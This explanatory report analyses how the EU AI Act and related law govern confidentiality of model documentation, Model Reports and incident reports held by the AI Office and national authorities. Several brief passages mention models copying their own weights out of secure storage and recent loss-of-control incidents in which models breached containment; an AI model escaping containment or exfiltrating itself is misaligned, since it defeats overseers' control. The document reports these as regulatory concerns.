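# Confidentiality of general-purpose AI model documentation held by the EU AI Office and national authorities

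## What do model providers give to EU regulators?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many of those products. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must document how it built and tested the model. If the model is at the frontier of capability, the law treats it as a model with systemic risk. The company must then also assess and reduce the dangers the model could pose to public health, security or society as a whole, and report serious incidents.

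The documents that model providers give EU regulators contain trade secrets and details that would help a thief or an attacker, so Article 78 of the AI Act requires regulators to keep them confidential. An older law, Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001, gives the public a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold. The same document can therefore be subject to both laws.

### The provider, the AI Office and the national authorities

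Article 3 of the Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines a "provider" as any person, company or public body that develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds its model into its own product and offers that product in the EU is also covered, even if it never offers the model separately. There is a narrow exception for inessential internal uses that affect nobody's rights and involve no systemic risk.

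The AI Office, which receives the providers' reports, is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. Article 3 of the Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore holds any report that reaches the AI Office. This matters because the public right of access applies to the Commission.

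activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National regulators cannot enforce these rules themselves, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers when their own tasks require it. The official reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of centralised expertise and synergies at Union level. Whether or not legislators had secrecy in mind, the arrangement also means that the most sensitive documents go first to one authority rather than twenty-seven.

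National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products in each Member State, supervise most AI systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161* shows the original division of labour, in which the AI Office supervises a system when the same provider made both the system and the model inside it, and national authorities supervise the rest. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, describes the result as a hybrid model, supported by a board, a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum.

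In July 2026 the legislators changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office is also exclusively competent where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group, and where the system is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company made both the model and the system, including those in critical infrastructure, in the courts and in products that already have their own EU safety rules. So an assistant that a developer builds on its own model will normally fall to the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that an unrelated software firm builds on the same model falls to a national authority.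 That authority may then need information that only the model's provider can give.

### What arrives unasked, and what waits for a request

Most of the detail about documentation comes from the Code of Practice rather than the Act itself. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it are called "signatories". Providers send some of the material described below to the AI Office automatically and keep the rest until a regulator asks for it.

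| Material | Who owes it | Automatic or on request | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model with systemic risk | Its provider | Automatic | When the provider knows it is developing such a model |
| Model Documentation | All providers, except those of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk | On request | Deadline in the request |
| Framework | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Automatic | Within five business days of internal approval |
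| Model Report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Automatic | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Serious incident report | Providers of systemic-risk models | Automatic | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Further detail on architecture, evaluations and safety measures | Signatories with systemic-risk models | On request | When the AI Office asks |
| Other information under Article 91 | All providers | On request | Deadline in the request |
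| Access to the model for an evaluation under Article 92 | Any provider whose model the Commission decides to evaluate | On request, by formal decision | Deadline in the decision |

The AI Office does not routinely hold the Model Documentation, the most basic of these papers. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date so that they can supply it on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use. Annex XII lists what providers must tell downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. This information is less detailed and covers what the model can do, its limits and how to integrate it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both requirements if they publish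 the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Signatories keep past versions of their Model Documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, but the AI Office may have no copy of a particular element until it asks for it. A public right to documents that an institution holds is of little use while only the provider has the document.

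Article 53 names national authorities alongside the AI Office as recipients of the documentation. But under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, signatories answer to the AI Office, which can request information on a national authority's behalf when it is strictly necessary for that authority's supervisory work. The typical case is a high-risk system whose provider did not make the model, such as the recruitment tool above.

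Article 91 gives the Commission a general power to demand documents and information, which the AI Office can use to get more than the standard form covers. Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself. The procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, require the Commission to specify in its decision what access it wants and by when. That access can include source code and model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

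Incident reports are the most urgent papers on the list. In the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set deadlines that run from the moment the signatory learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model's copying of its own weights out of secure storage;
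- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

While an incident is unresolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The complete account includes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Someone who obtained it could use it to repeat the incident. Signatories can also send these reports directly to national authorities, "as applicable", whereas other documents generally go to a single recipient.

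The Framework is the least sensitive document of the set because it describes a company's methods across all its models, not the results for any one of them. But it does contain forecasts that would interest competitors. For each risk it grades by severity, the company must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

Some of the information the AI Office holds about a model comes from parties other than its provider. Downstream providers can lodge complaints with the European Commission about the providers of models they use, for instance over missing documentation. If the signatory arranges it, outside evaluators who tested a model can send the AI Office an account of the access they received.

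### Inside a Model Report

The Model Report is the fullest account of a frontier model that a regulator receives without asking, and most arguments about secrecy and disclosure will be about it. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code, in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, specify what the report must contain.

The report first describes the model, including its general architecture, what it can do and tends to do, how the signatory trained it and on what data, and how it differs from the signatory's other models (Measure 7.1). It also covers how people use the model and are likely to use it, including any use in building or supervising other models. The signatory must specify how it intends the model to behave by giving the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types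 anything). The signatory can provide this specification as a link, and a specification it has already published needs no confidentiality protection.

Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including its safety margins, and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders, such as independent evaluators, influenced the decision.

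Measure 7.3 covers the evidence in the report. It requires all model evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring, the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities and, where one exists, the comparison with human performance. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory adds at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples let an official see what a test looked like and whether the scoring seems sensible, but they are too few to estimate the score independently. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for a larger sample afterwards. Samples from some evaluations, such as those on biological weapons, may be dangerous to publish.

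Under the same Measure, the report describes every safety mitigation and its known limitations, as well as all the security measures that protect the model from theft and the kinds of attacker they are meant to stop. It also gives a high-level description of the techniques and assets the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ in capability, and what new safeguards the company has in mind. Under the Code's recitals, the AI Office should understand information about future business as subject to change.

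Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to attach any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. These outside experts still decide whether to publish their findings. If the signatory used no independent evaluator, it must explain why the Code permitted that. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risk landscape beyond the model itself. Examples include newly discovered scaling laws (regularities in how performance grows with size, data or computing power), more efficient architectures, and signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. A scaling law that points to a new way of improving models may be the most commercially valuable information in the file.

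Some of a Model Report may already be on the company's website. Other parts, if disclosed, would embarrass the company, help a competitor or help an attacker. Smaller companies may give less detail.

Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws" that bind the signatory. Signatories cannot redact material at this stage because it is commercially sensitive, so the protection of trade secrets depends entirely on what the regulator does afterwards. The national security exception is not limited to the laws of EU Member States, and its wording could allow an American developer to rely on American law. Signatories must provide access through a public link or a secure channel that the AI Office specifies.

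A signatory may submit its report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report with the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5 without delay. Updates are due within five business days of internal approval. For its most capable models, a signatory sends an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as no riskier than a model already shown to be safe.

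### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must submit Model Reports like the others, but the Commission notes that it has to demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

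Signing the Code of Practice gives providers a convenient way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, made up of Member State representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. But adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The July 2026 amendments make explicit that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity; only a harmonised European standard would create one. The amendments also removed the need for the Commission to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

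A provider that does not sign the Code of Practice must show what Article 55 calls "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It has the same duties as a signatory: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. It does not have to submit a Model Report or a Framework, because the Code created those documents and the Act does not mention them. The AI Office can still use Article 91 to demand the same facts, but it has to know what to ask for. Articles 53 and 55 both apply Article 78's confidentiality rules to the information regulators obtain, whether or not the provider has signed the Code.

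### When the duties and powers began

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office received information during that year and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which remain its preferred first tool. Much of what the AI Office knows may therefore have come through cooperation rather than formal demands.

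Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel providers to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can request information, obtain access to models, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Frontier developers replace their models so quickly that this grace period probably covers few of the most capable models still in wide use.

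The Digital Omnibus did not change those dates, but it postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. National authorities would mainly need a model's documentation to check such systems, so they are unlikely to send the AI Office many requests for it before the end of 2027.

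## What does Article 78 require of regulators?

Article 78 requires the people who apply the AI Act to "respect the confidentiality" of what they learn in that work. It covers the whole Act, from product certification to border control, and does not mention Model Reports, evaluations or model weights. How it applies to them depends largely on law outside the Act, namely the EU's trade secrets directive, a Treaty article on professional secrecy, and a court judgment about a cartel of Austrian banks.

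### Whom the duty binds, and since when

Article 78(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (the organisations that certify products before sale) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". That last phrase covers non-employees who work for a regulator, such as a contractor who tests a model or an expert on the scientific panel. It probably does not cover a journalist who receives a leaked report, because the paragraph applies to information that people obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", and a journalist has no tasks under the Act.

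Article 53(7), in the European Commission's current text, and Article 55(3), in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, extend Article 78 to model documentation. Regulators would have a duty of confidentiality even without these provisions, because Article 78(1) already covers whatever they obtain in their work, including a Model Report and anything a provider told the AI Office informally during the first year.

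Article 53(7) covers any documentation "obtained pursuant to this Article" and does not specify who obtained it. Downstream providers also receive documentation under Article 53, so on a literal reading a software firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has to follow Article 78 too. Legislators probably did not intend this. A separate clause of Article 53 deals with trade secrets in the documentation a model's provider gives such firms, and a contract between the two companies will usually set the confidentiality terms.

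Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 70* requires all national competent authorities to comply with Article 78. This includes the notifying authorities that approve and monitor notified bodies, although Article 78(1) does not name these authorities.

Article 78's confidentiality duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113 sets the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026 but makes an exception for Article 78 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, also gives the 2025 date. Some websites mistakenly give the general date, including artificialintelligenceact.eu in *Article 78*. The difference matters because the AI Office was already receiving information from providers in the year between the two dates. The EU's Digital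 Omnibus did not change the 2025 date or amend Article 78.

### The five protected interests

Regulators must handle information in a way that protects, "in particular":

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings;
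- classified information.

The words "in particular" mean that Article 78 can protect interests beyond those it lists. Personal data, such as a user's conversation in an incident report, is not listed, but EU data protection law covers it separately.

Only the first interest belongs to companies. A provider can agree to the release of its own trade secrets, but it cannot waive the public's interest in security or in a working investigation. The AI Office may also have secrets of its own, such as a private set of test questions. If these leaked, developers could train their models on the answers, and the test would no longer reliably measure what the models can do. The Office could keep the questions confidential to protect its evaluations, even though no company owns them.

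### Two tests for a secret

Article 78 protects trade secrets without defining them. The definition comes from Article 2 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943, which *The Trade Secrets Directive* (2024) quotes. Information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

1. People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, either as a whole or in its precise configuration.
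2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Companies do not register trade secrets as they do patents, so whether a trade secret exists depends on the facts. If a company describes its model's architecture in a blog post, the architecture immediately stops being a trade secret.

"Confidential business information" is a looser term, and the directive does not define it. For information that the Commission holds, the usual starting point is *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (T-198/03). In 2002 the Commission fined eight Austrian banks about €124 million for running a cartel and prepared to publish its decision. Bank Austria tried to keep part of the text out of the public version. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected the challenge in 2006 and set out when professional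 secrecy covers a piece of information:

1. Only a limited number of people know it.
2. Its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to third parties.
3. The interests that disclosure could harm are, objectively, worthy of protection.

The assessment involves weighing the interests that oppose disclosure against the public interest in open institutions. Bank Austria lost largely because the court saw no need to give special protection to a fined company's wish to hide the details of its offence.

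The directive's definition depends on commercial value, while the *Bank Austria* test depends on harm, including harm to people unconnected to the company. The two lead to the same result for most business documents, but not for parts of a model's file.

### Three items from a model's file

The proportions of computer code, web pages, licensed books and machine-generated text in a model's training data fit the trade secret definition well. Rivals may know every source without knowing the proportions, which are a "precise configuration" in the directive's sense, and finding good proportions takes many expensive training runs. The provider must publish a summary of its training content, so it cannot claim that the broad categories are secret.

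The mix would normally pass the *Bank Austria* test as well. If it revealed the use of pirated books, the provider's interest in hiding that fact would deserve less protection. That argument is weaker when an infringement is only suspected, because in *Bank Austria* the Commission had already established one. Information can also lose protection as it ages. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice treated information at least five years old as normally no longer confidential, unless the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. Few training recipes from 2021 would still be essential today.

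A dangerous-capability score is harder to classify. Suppose a model completes 60 percent of the tasks in a test of whether it can help with biological weapons, and the provider has not published the result. A rival would learn little about how to build a model from the score. Outsiders may also be able to measure something similar. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that the directive allows people to acquire a trade secret by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product.

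The provider would reply that a bad score could drive customers away. Recital 14 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) gives this some support, because it treats harm to a company's business or financial interests as evidence of commercial value. But taken far enough, the argument would make every embarrassing fact a trade secret. *Bank Austria* limits it by requiring that the harm be serious and the interest worthy of protection. A headline score seems unlikely to meet both conditions, especially where competitors publish theirs.

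A description of a safeguard's weakness may need to stay confidential even if it isn't a trade secret. For example, a passage might explain how a user can get past the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. Keeping it secret gives the provider no commercial lead. Rivals may already know about the weakness, since developers have reason to warn each other about such attacks, and information that circulates among rivals is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret. But publication could help someone make a nerve agent. Article 78(1)(c) protects public security regardless of who owns the information or what it is worth, and harm to third parties counts under *Bank Austria*.

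The ground for confidentiality affects what can be disclosed and when. The provider's consent does not lift the protection of public security, and the exception for revealing wrongdoing applies only to commercial secrets. But the security ground lasts only while the weakness remains in this model or others that share it. It should also cover less of the text. An attacker would find the method that defeated a filter very useful, but would gain little from knowing that the filter failed in a tenth of tests. A provider that cites security to withhold the failure rate as well may be protecting its reputation.

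### The exception for revealing wrongdoing

Article 78(1)(a) protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. Those cases appear in the European Union's *Article 5 Exceptions*, which requires Member States to ensure that courts dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant acted:

- to exercise freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the media;
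- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, for the purpose of protecting the general public interest;
- as a worker who told workers' representatives something they needed for their role;
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

These are defences for someone whom a company has sued, so they fit awkwardly into a list of a regulator's duties. The reference to them could mean that the regulator may use them too. On that reading, the AI Office could publish trade secrets from a Model Report if they proved that the company had lied about a dangerous model. A more cautious reading is that the clause removes one obstacle to disclosure but gives the regulator no power to publish.

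The cautious reading has stronger support. Under Article 1 of the directive, other EU and national rules determine when public authorities may disclose information that businesses have submitted. The Cyber Resilience Act contains nearly the same clause (Springlex, *Article 63 Confidentiality*, 2024), which suggests standard drafting rather than a decision about AI. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, by contrast, gives regulators a direct exception, protecting trade secrets "unless disclosure is in the public interest". No EU court appears to have ruled on the clause in the AI Act.

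Suppose an engineer in Paris discovers that their employer left a failed test out of its Model Report. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to reports of infringements, so the engineer can go straight to a public authority. Disclosing trade secrets to the authority is lawful if the engineer had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The authority must protect the engineer's identity and may use the trade secrets only as needed to follow up.

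Going to the press is riskier because the engineer must normally have reported to an authority first and seen no appropriate action. The directive makes exceptions for an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, and for cases where a report to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

Article 78 applies to reports that the AI Office receives through its online reporting tool, because the Office obtains that information in its work. The tool opened in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can ask a whistleblower follow-up questions without learning their identity. Article 87, which extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, did not apply until 2 August 2026. Until then, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on anonymity and the Article 5 defence. The Directive also works through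 Member States' national laws, so it protects an employee in California much less than one in Paris.

An AI Office official who thinks the Office itself is concealing a danger has more limited options for reporting it. The EU's Staff Regulations protect officials who report serious wrongdoing to their superiors or to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If nothing happens within the set time, the official can report it to the heads of certain other EU institutions or to the European Ombudsman. These rules do not protect an official who goes straight to a newspaper.

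### Exchanges and warnings

Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality duties in the article's first three paragraphs do not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission, Member States and notified bodies to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. They also do not affect anyone's obligation to provide information under national criminal law. If an incident report shows that criminals are using a model to break into hospital networks, confidentiality alone does not justify the AI Office keeping this from national authorities.

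The paragraph only preserves powers that exist elsewhere, so a public warning needs its own legal basis. For AI systems, Article 17 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, provides a clear one. It requires authorities to publish what they consider relevant to protecting end users, while respecting commercial secrecy. The Digital Omnibus applies that article to the AI Office when it supervises AI systems. The Act's rules on supervising models do not include an equally direct requirement to publish. The AI Office therefore has a firmer basis for warning the public about a chatbot than about the model inside it, even when the danger comes from the model.

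Article 78(3) mainly concerns AI systems used by police, border and asylum authorities. If disclosing confidential information that regulators have exchanged about such a system would endanger security, they must first consult the national authority that provided the information and the system's user. This would affect a general-purpose model only in unusual cases, such as when a police tool runs on a commercial model.

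### What stands behind the duty

The AI Act sets no fine for a regulator that breaches Article 78. The consequences for the Commission come from older law. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids members of the institutions, committee members, officials and other staff to disclose information "of the kind covered by the obligation of professional secrecy". The ban specifically includes information about businesses and still applies after people leave their posts.

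Article 17 of the Staff Regulations also bans the unauthorised disclosure of anything an official has learned at work, unless it is already public. The ban extends to temporary and contract staff, which matters because the AI Office hires technical specialists on fixed contracts. A leak can lead to disciplinary action, including dismissal. Officials who leave must notify the Commission of any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid the move or attach conditions. This rule would cover an engineer who moves from the AI Office to a frontier developer.

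Outside contractors may not count as EU staff under Article 339. If they don't, their duty of confidentiality comes from the broad wording of Article 78(1) and any confidentiality terms in their contracts. National officials are bound by their own country's secrecy rules, so the penalty for the same leak can vary between Member States.

A company harmed by a leak from an EU institution can sue for damages within five years under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives it rights, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage.

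In the best-known case, Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence of the company's anti-competitive practices. The company identified him as the source, and the Swiss police arrested him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for failing to warn Adams after it learned that the company was considering a prosecution. But the Commission had to pay for only half the damage, partly because Adams had not warned it that the documents could reveal their source.

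In *Idromacchine v Commission* (2011), the Commission had published a decision that named a small Italian manufacturer as the supplier of defective tanks. The General Court applied the *Bank Austria* test and found that the Commission did not need to publish the name. It awarded the company €20,000 for harm to its reputation but rejected a much larger claim for financial loss. Reputation can therefore deserve protection, at least where the Commission could explain its decision just as well without the damaging detail.

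A developer whose training method leaked would have trouble recovering anything close to its loss. It would have to show that the leak came from the Commission rather than from its own staff or an outside evaluator, and that a rival had profited from it. If hackers had stolen the file, the claim would depend largely on whether the Commission had met its cybersecurity duties under Article 78(2). Damages are a weak remedy because a secret worth billions loses that value once it leaks, so developers have good reason to care more about how the AI Office stores their documents than about compensation.

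### A ban or a qualified duty?

Article 78 requires regulators to "respect the confidentiality" of the information they receive, but the rest of the article makes it difficult to read this as a ban on all disclosure. Regulators owe the duty "in accordance with Union or national law", a phrase that the European Commission's *Recital 167* repeats. They must handle information "in such a manner as to protect" certain interests, which ties the duty to a purpose. A total ban would also leave no room for the Article 5 exception or the warnings in paragraph 4.

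Under Article 339 and *Bank Austria*, the Commission must weigh the public interest when deciding whether information is confidential. This would be true even if "in accordance with Union or national law" only identified which secrecy rules each authority must follow and did not let other laws override them, as a defender of the strict reading could argue.

EU legislators have written stricter bans on disclosure elsewhere. The 2004 directive on markets in financial instruments forbade supervisors to divulge confidential information "to any person or authority whatsoever", except in summary form or in listed cases. Even under that wording, the Court of Justice held in *Baumeister* (2018) that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act are more flexible still. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, they limit the use of information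 from its investigations to the purposes of the Act, but make clear that the rules on access to the file do not stop the Office from disclosing what it needs to prove an infringement.

Some critics think Article 78 already protects confidentiality too strongly. Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that companies can use it to keep material from regulators. The essay quotes Article 78 as stating that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the adopted text does not contain those words. Article 78 also does not give companies a general right to withhold trade secrets. It limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary", and a trade secret can be strictly necessary to a risk assessment.

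Gauci's argument has better support in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 case about a credit-scoring company that refused to explain an automated decision to the person it affected. The Court of Justice held that trade secrecy does not automatically justify refusal and that an authority or court must weigh the interests case by case. The judgment rests on a right in data protection law, and members of the public have no comparable right to an explanation of a Model Report, but it does show that a bare claim of trade secrecy carries little weight in the EU courts.

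Marking every page of a Model Report "confidential" does not settle what the AI Office may do with it. But an official who wants to release part of the report still needs a legal basis outside Article 78, and the most obvious candidate is the public right of access to EU documents.

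## Who else may see the material?

The AI Act has no single list of who may see a Model Report after a developer sends it to the AI Office. About a dozen provisions, some of them in other laws, give others a claim to information about the model. Most lead to an extract or a progress update rather than the report itself.

| Possible reader | Legal route | What the reader can expect |
|---|---|---|
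| Scientific panel | Article 91(3) and the panel's 2025 rules | Requested information, for up to three experts |
| AI Board | Articles 66, 90 and 92 | News of what the AI Office is doing |
| Market surveillance authority | Article 75(3) | What the AI Office considers relevant to one high-risk system |
| Fundamental rights body | Article 77 | What its mandate requires, through the market surveillance authority |
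| Regulator outside the EU | Article 78(5) | Nothing, unless a confidentiality arrangement exists |
| European Parliament | EU Treaties and an agreement with the Commission | At best, a supervised reading |
| European Ombudsman | The Ombudsman's 2021 Statute | The file relevant to an inquiry |
| Court of Auditors | Article 287 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Documents necessary for an audit |
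| Downstream provider | Articles 53 and 25, and a contract | Integration information from the developer |

### Inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so sharing a Model Report with another Commission department does not legally count as disclosing it outside the body it was addressed to. The Commission's internal security rules limit its circulation more, because they restrict sensitive unclassified documents to people with a need to know.

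In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, before the Commission could compel anyone to provide access to a model. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had not decided who would use that access. Its spokesperson named the AI Office, DG Connect (a Commission department) and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) as candidates. ENISA is a separate legal body, so sending it a Model Report would be a disclosure outside the Commission. Article 78 would bind ENISA if it received the report to help apply the Act.

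### Three experts out of sixty

The scientific panel has a stronger claim than most outsiders to see the material, since part of its job is to warn the AI Office about dangerous models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in academia, and the Commission says each has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

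Article 91(3) lets the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. The expert leading a task, called the rapporteur, obtains the authorisation of at least a third of the panel, which means 20 members at its present size.
2. The rapporteur shows that the task cannot go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
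3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the Office refuses, it must give reasons.
4. Once the provider has supplied the information, the rapporteur declares that they will use it only for the stated purpose and describes how they will keep it confidential.
5. The AI Office gives the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, access through secure means for a limited time.

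The AI Office can still refuse after the fourth step if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. It would then hold information it had collected for the panel but that the panel could not read. The rules do not require the Office to give reasons for this later refusal, and they provide no appeal. The Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests and its own decisions, so Member States should at least notice if it refuses often.

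Caution is justified because a professor's university account is probably easier to break into than the Commission's systems. But the arrangement also lets the AI Office control much of the evidence available to a body meant to alert the Office to risks it has missed.

These conditions cover information that the Commission requests on the panel's behalf. Providers usually submit Model Reports without such a request, and the rules do not expressly cover that case. The AI Office can presumably show parts of a report to experts whose advice it wants. The experts' general duty of confidentiality would apply, but the time limit and the restriction to a few readers would apply only if the Office imposed them.

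The restriction on readers also complicates the panel's main power, the qualified alert, which is a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. An alert needs a majority vote, or 31 of the panel's 60 members. If the evidence came through Article 91(3), about 57 members have no right to read it and would have to vote based on a summary without the confidential parts. Some may hesitate to support an alert on that basis.

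An expert who leaks information breaches Article 339 of the Treaty, and the Commission can dismiss them from the panel. National authorities can ask the panel for help with their own cases, but under the declaration of purpose, an expert who has read a developer's data for one task may not use it for another.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's members have since October 2026 contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and the changes each company had made since. Contributing questions does not give the panel a right to read the answers. Experts appointed by the Commission to test a model work under separate rules and may see far more.

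### The AI Board

Under the 2024 text of the Act, which AGORA reproduces, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model and inform the Board before acting on a qualified alert. The Board can give the Commission an opinion on the alert. To do so, the Member States' representatives on the Board need to know which model is involved and what the concern is, but no provision entitles them to the Model Report.

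The AI Office could still give Board members extracts, and Article 78 would bind them as people involved in applying the Act. But the Office has practical reasons to keep a full report out of the meeting papers. The Board can invite other authorities and experts to its meetings, and its sub-groups can admit members of the advisory forum as observers. The forum includes industry representatives, who may work for the developer's competitors, and it has no right to confidential reports either.

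### A national authority with a blocked investigation

Suppose the Dutch market surveillance authority suspects that a recruitment tool built on another company's model marks down older applicants. Under Article 74, the tool's maker must give the authority full access to its documentation and data sets where that is relevant and necessary, and to its source code if other checks have failed. The authority may therefore receive whatever the model's developer told the maker, without involving the AI Office. But the maker may not know how the developer filtered the training data, and the developer may refuse to explain.

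A national authority may be unable to conclude its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. If it has made "all appropriate efforts" to get that information, Article 75(3) allows it to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply without delay, and within 30 days at most, with any information it considers relevant to whether the system breaks the rules.

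The AI Office therefore chooses what to send. Legislators took this wording almost unchanged from the Market Surveillance Regulation, where it governs requests between national authorities. The same chapter of that regulation, which Article 75(3) applies by analogy, lets an authority refuse a request if the applicant has not shown that it needs the information, or if complying would substantially impair the authority's own work. The AI Office might use the second ground if it was conducting its own investigation of the developer.

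The Model Documentation, which describes the training data, is probably the useful document for the recruitment tool. A Model Report concerns systemic risks and would seldom help to prove age discrimination. It could matter more for a system that helps run a power grid, where the authority might need to know how easily an attacker can manipulate the model. Article 78 requires the national authority to protect what it receives, and its country's information laws may also apply to its copy.

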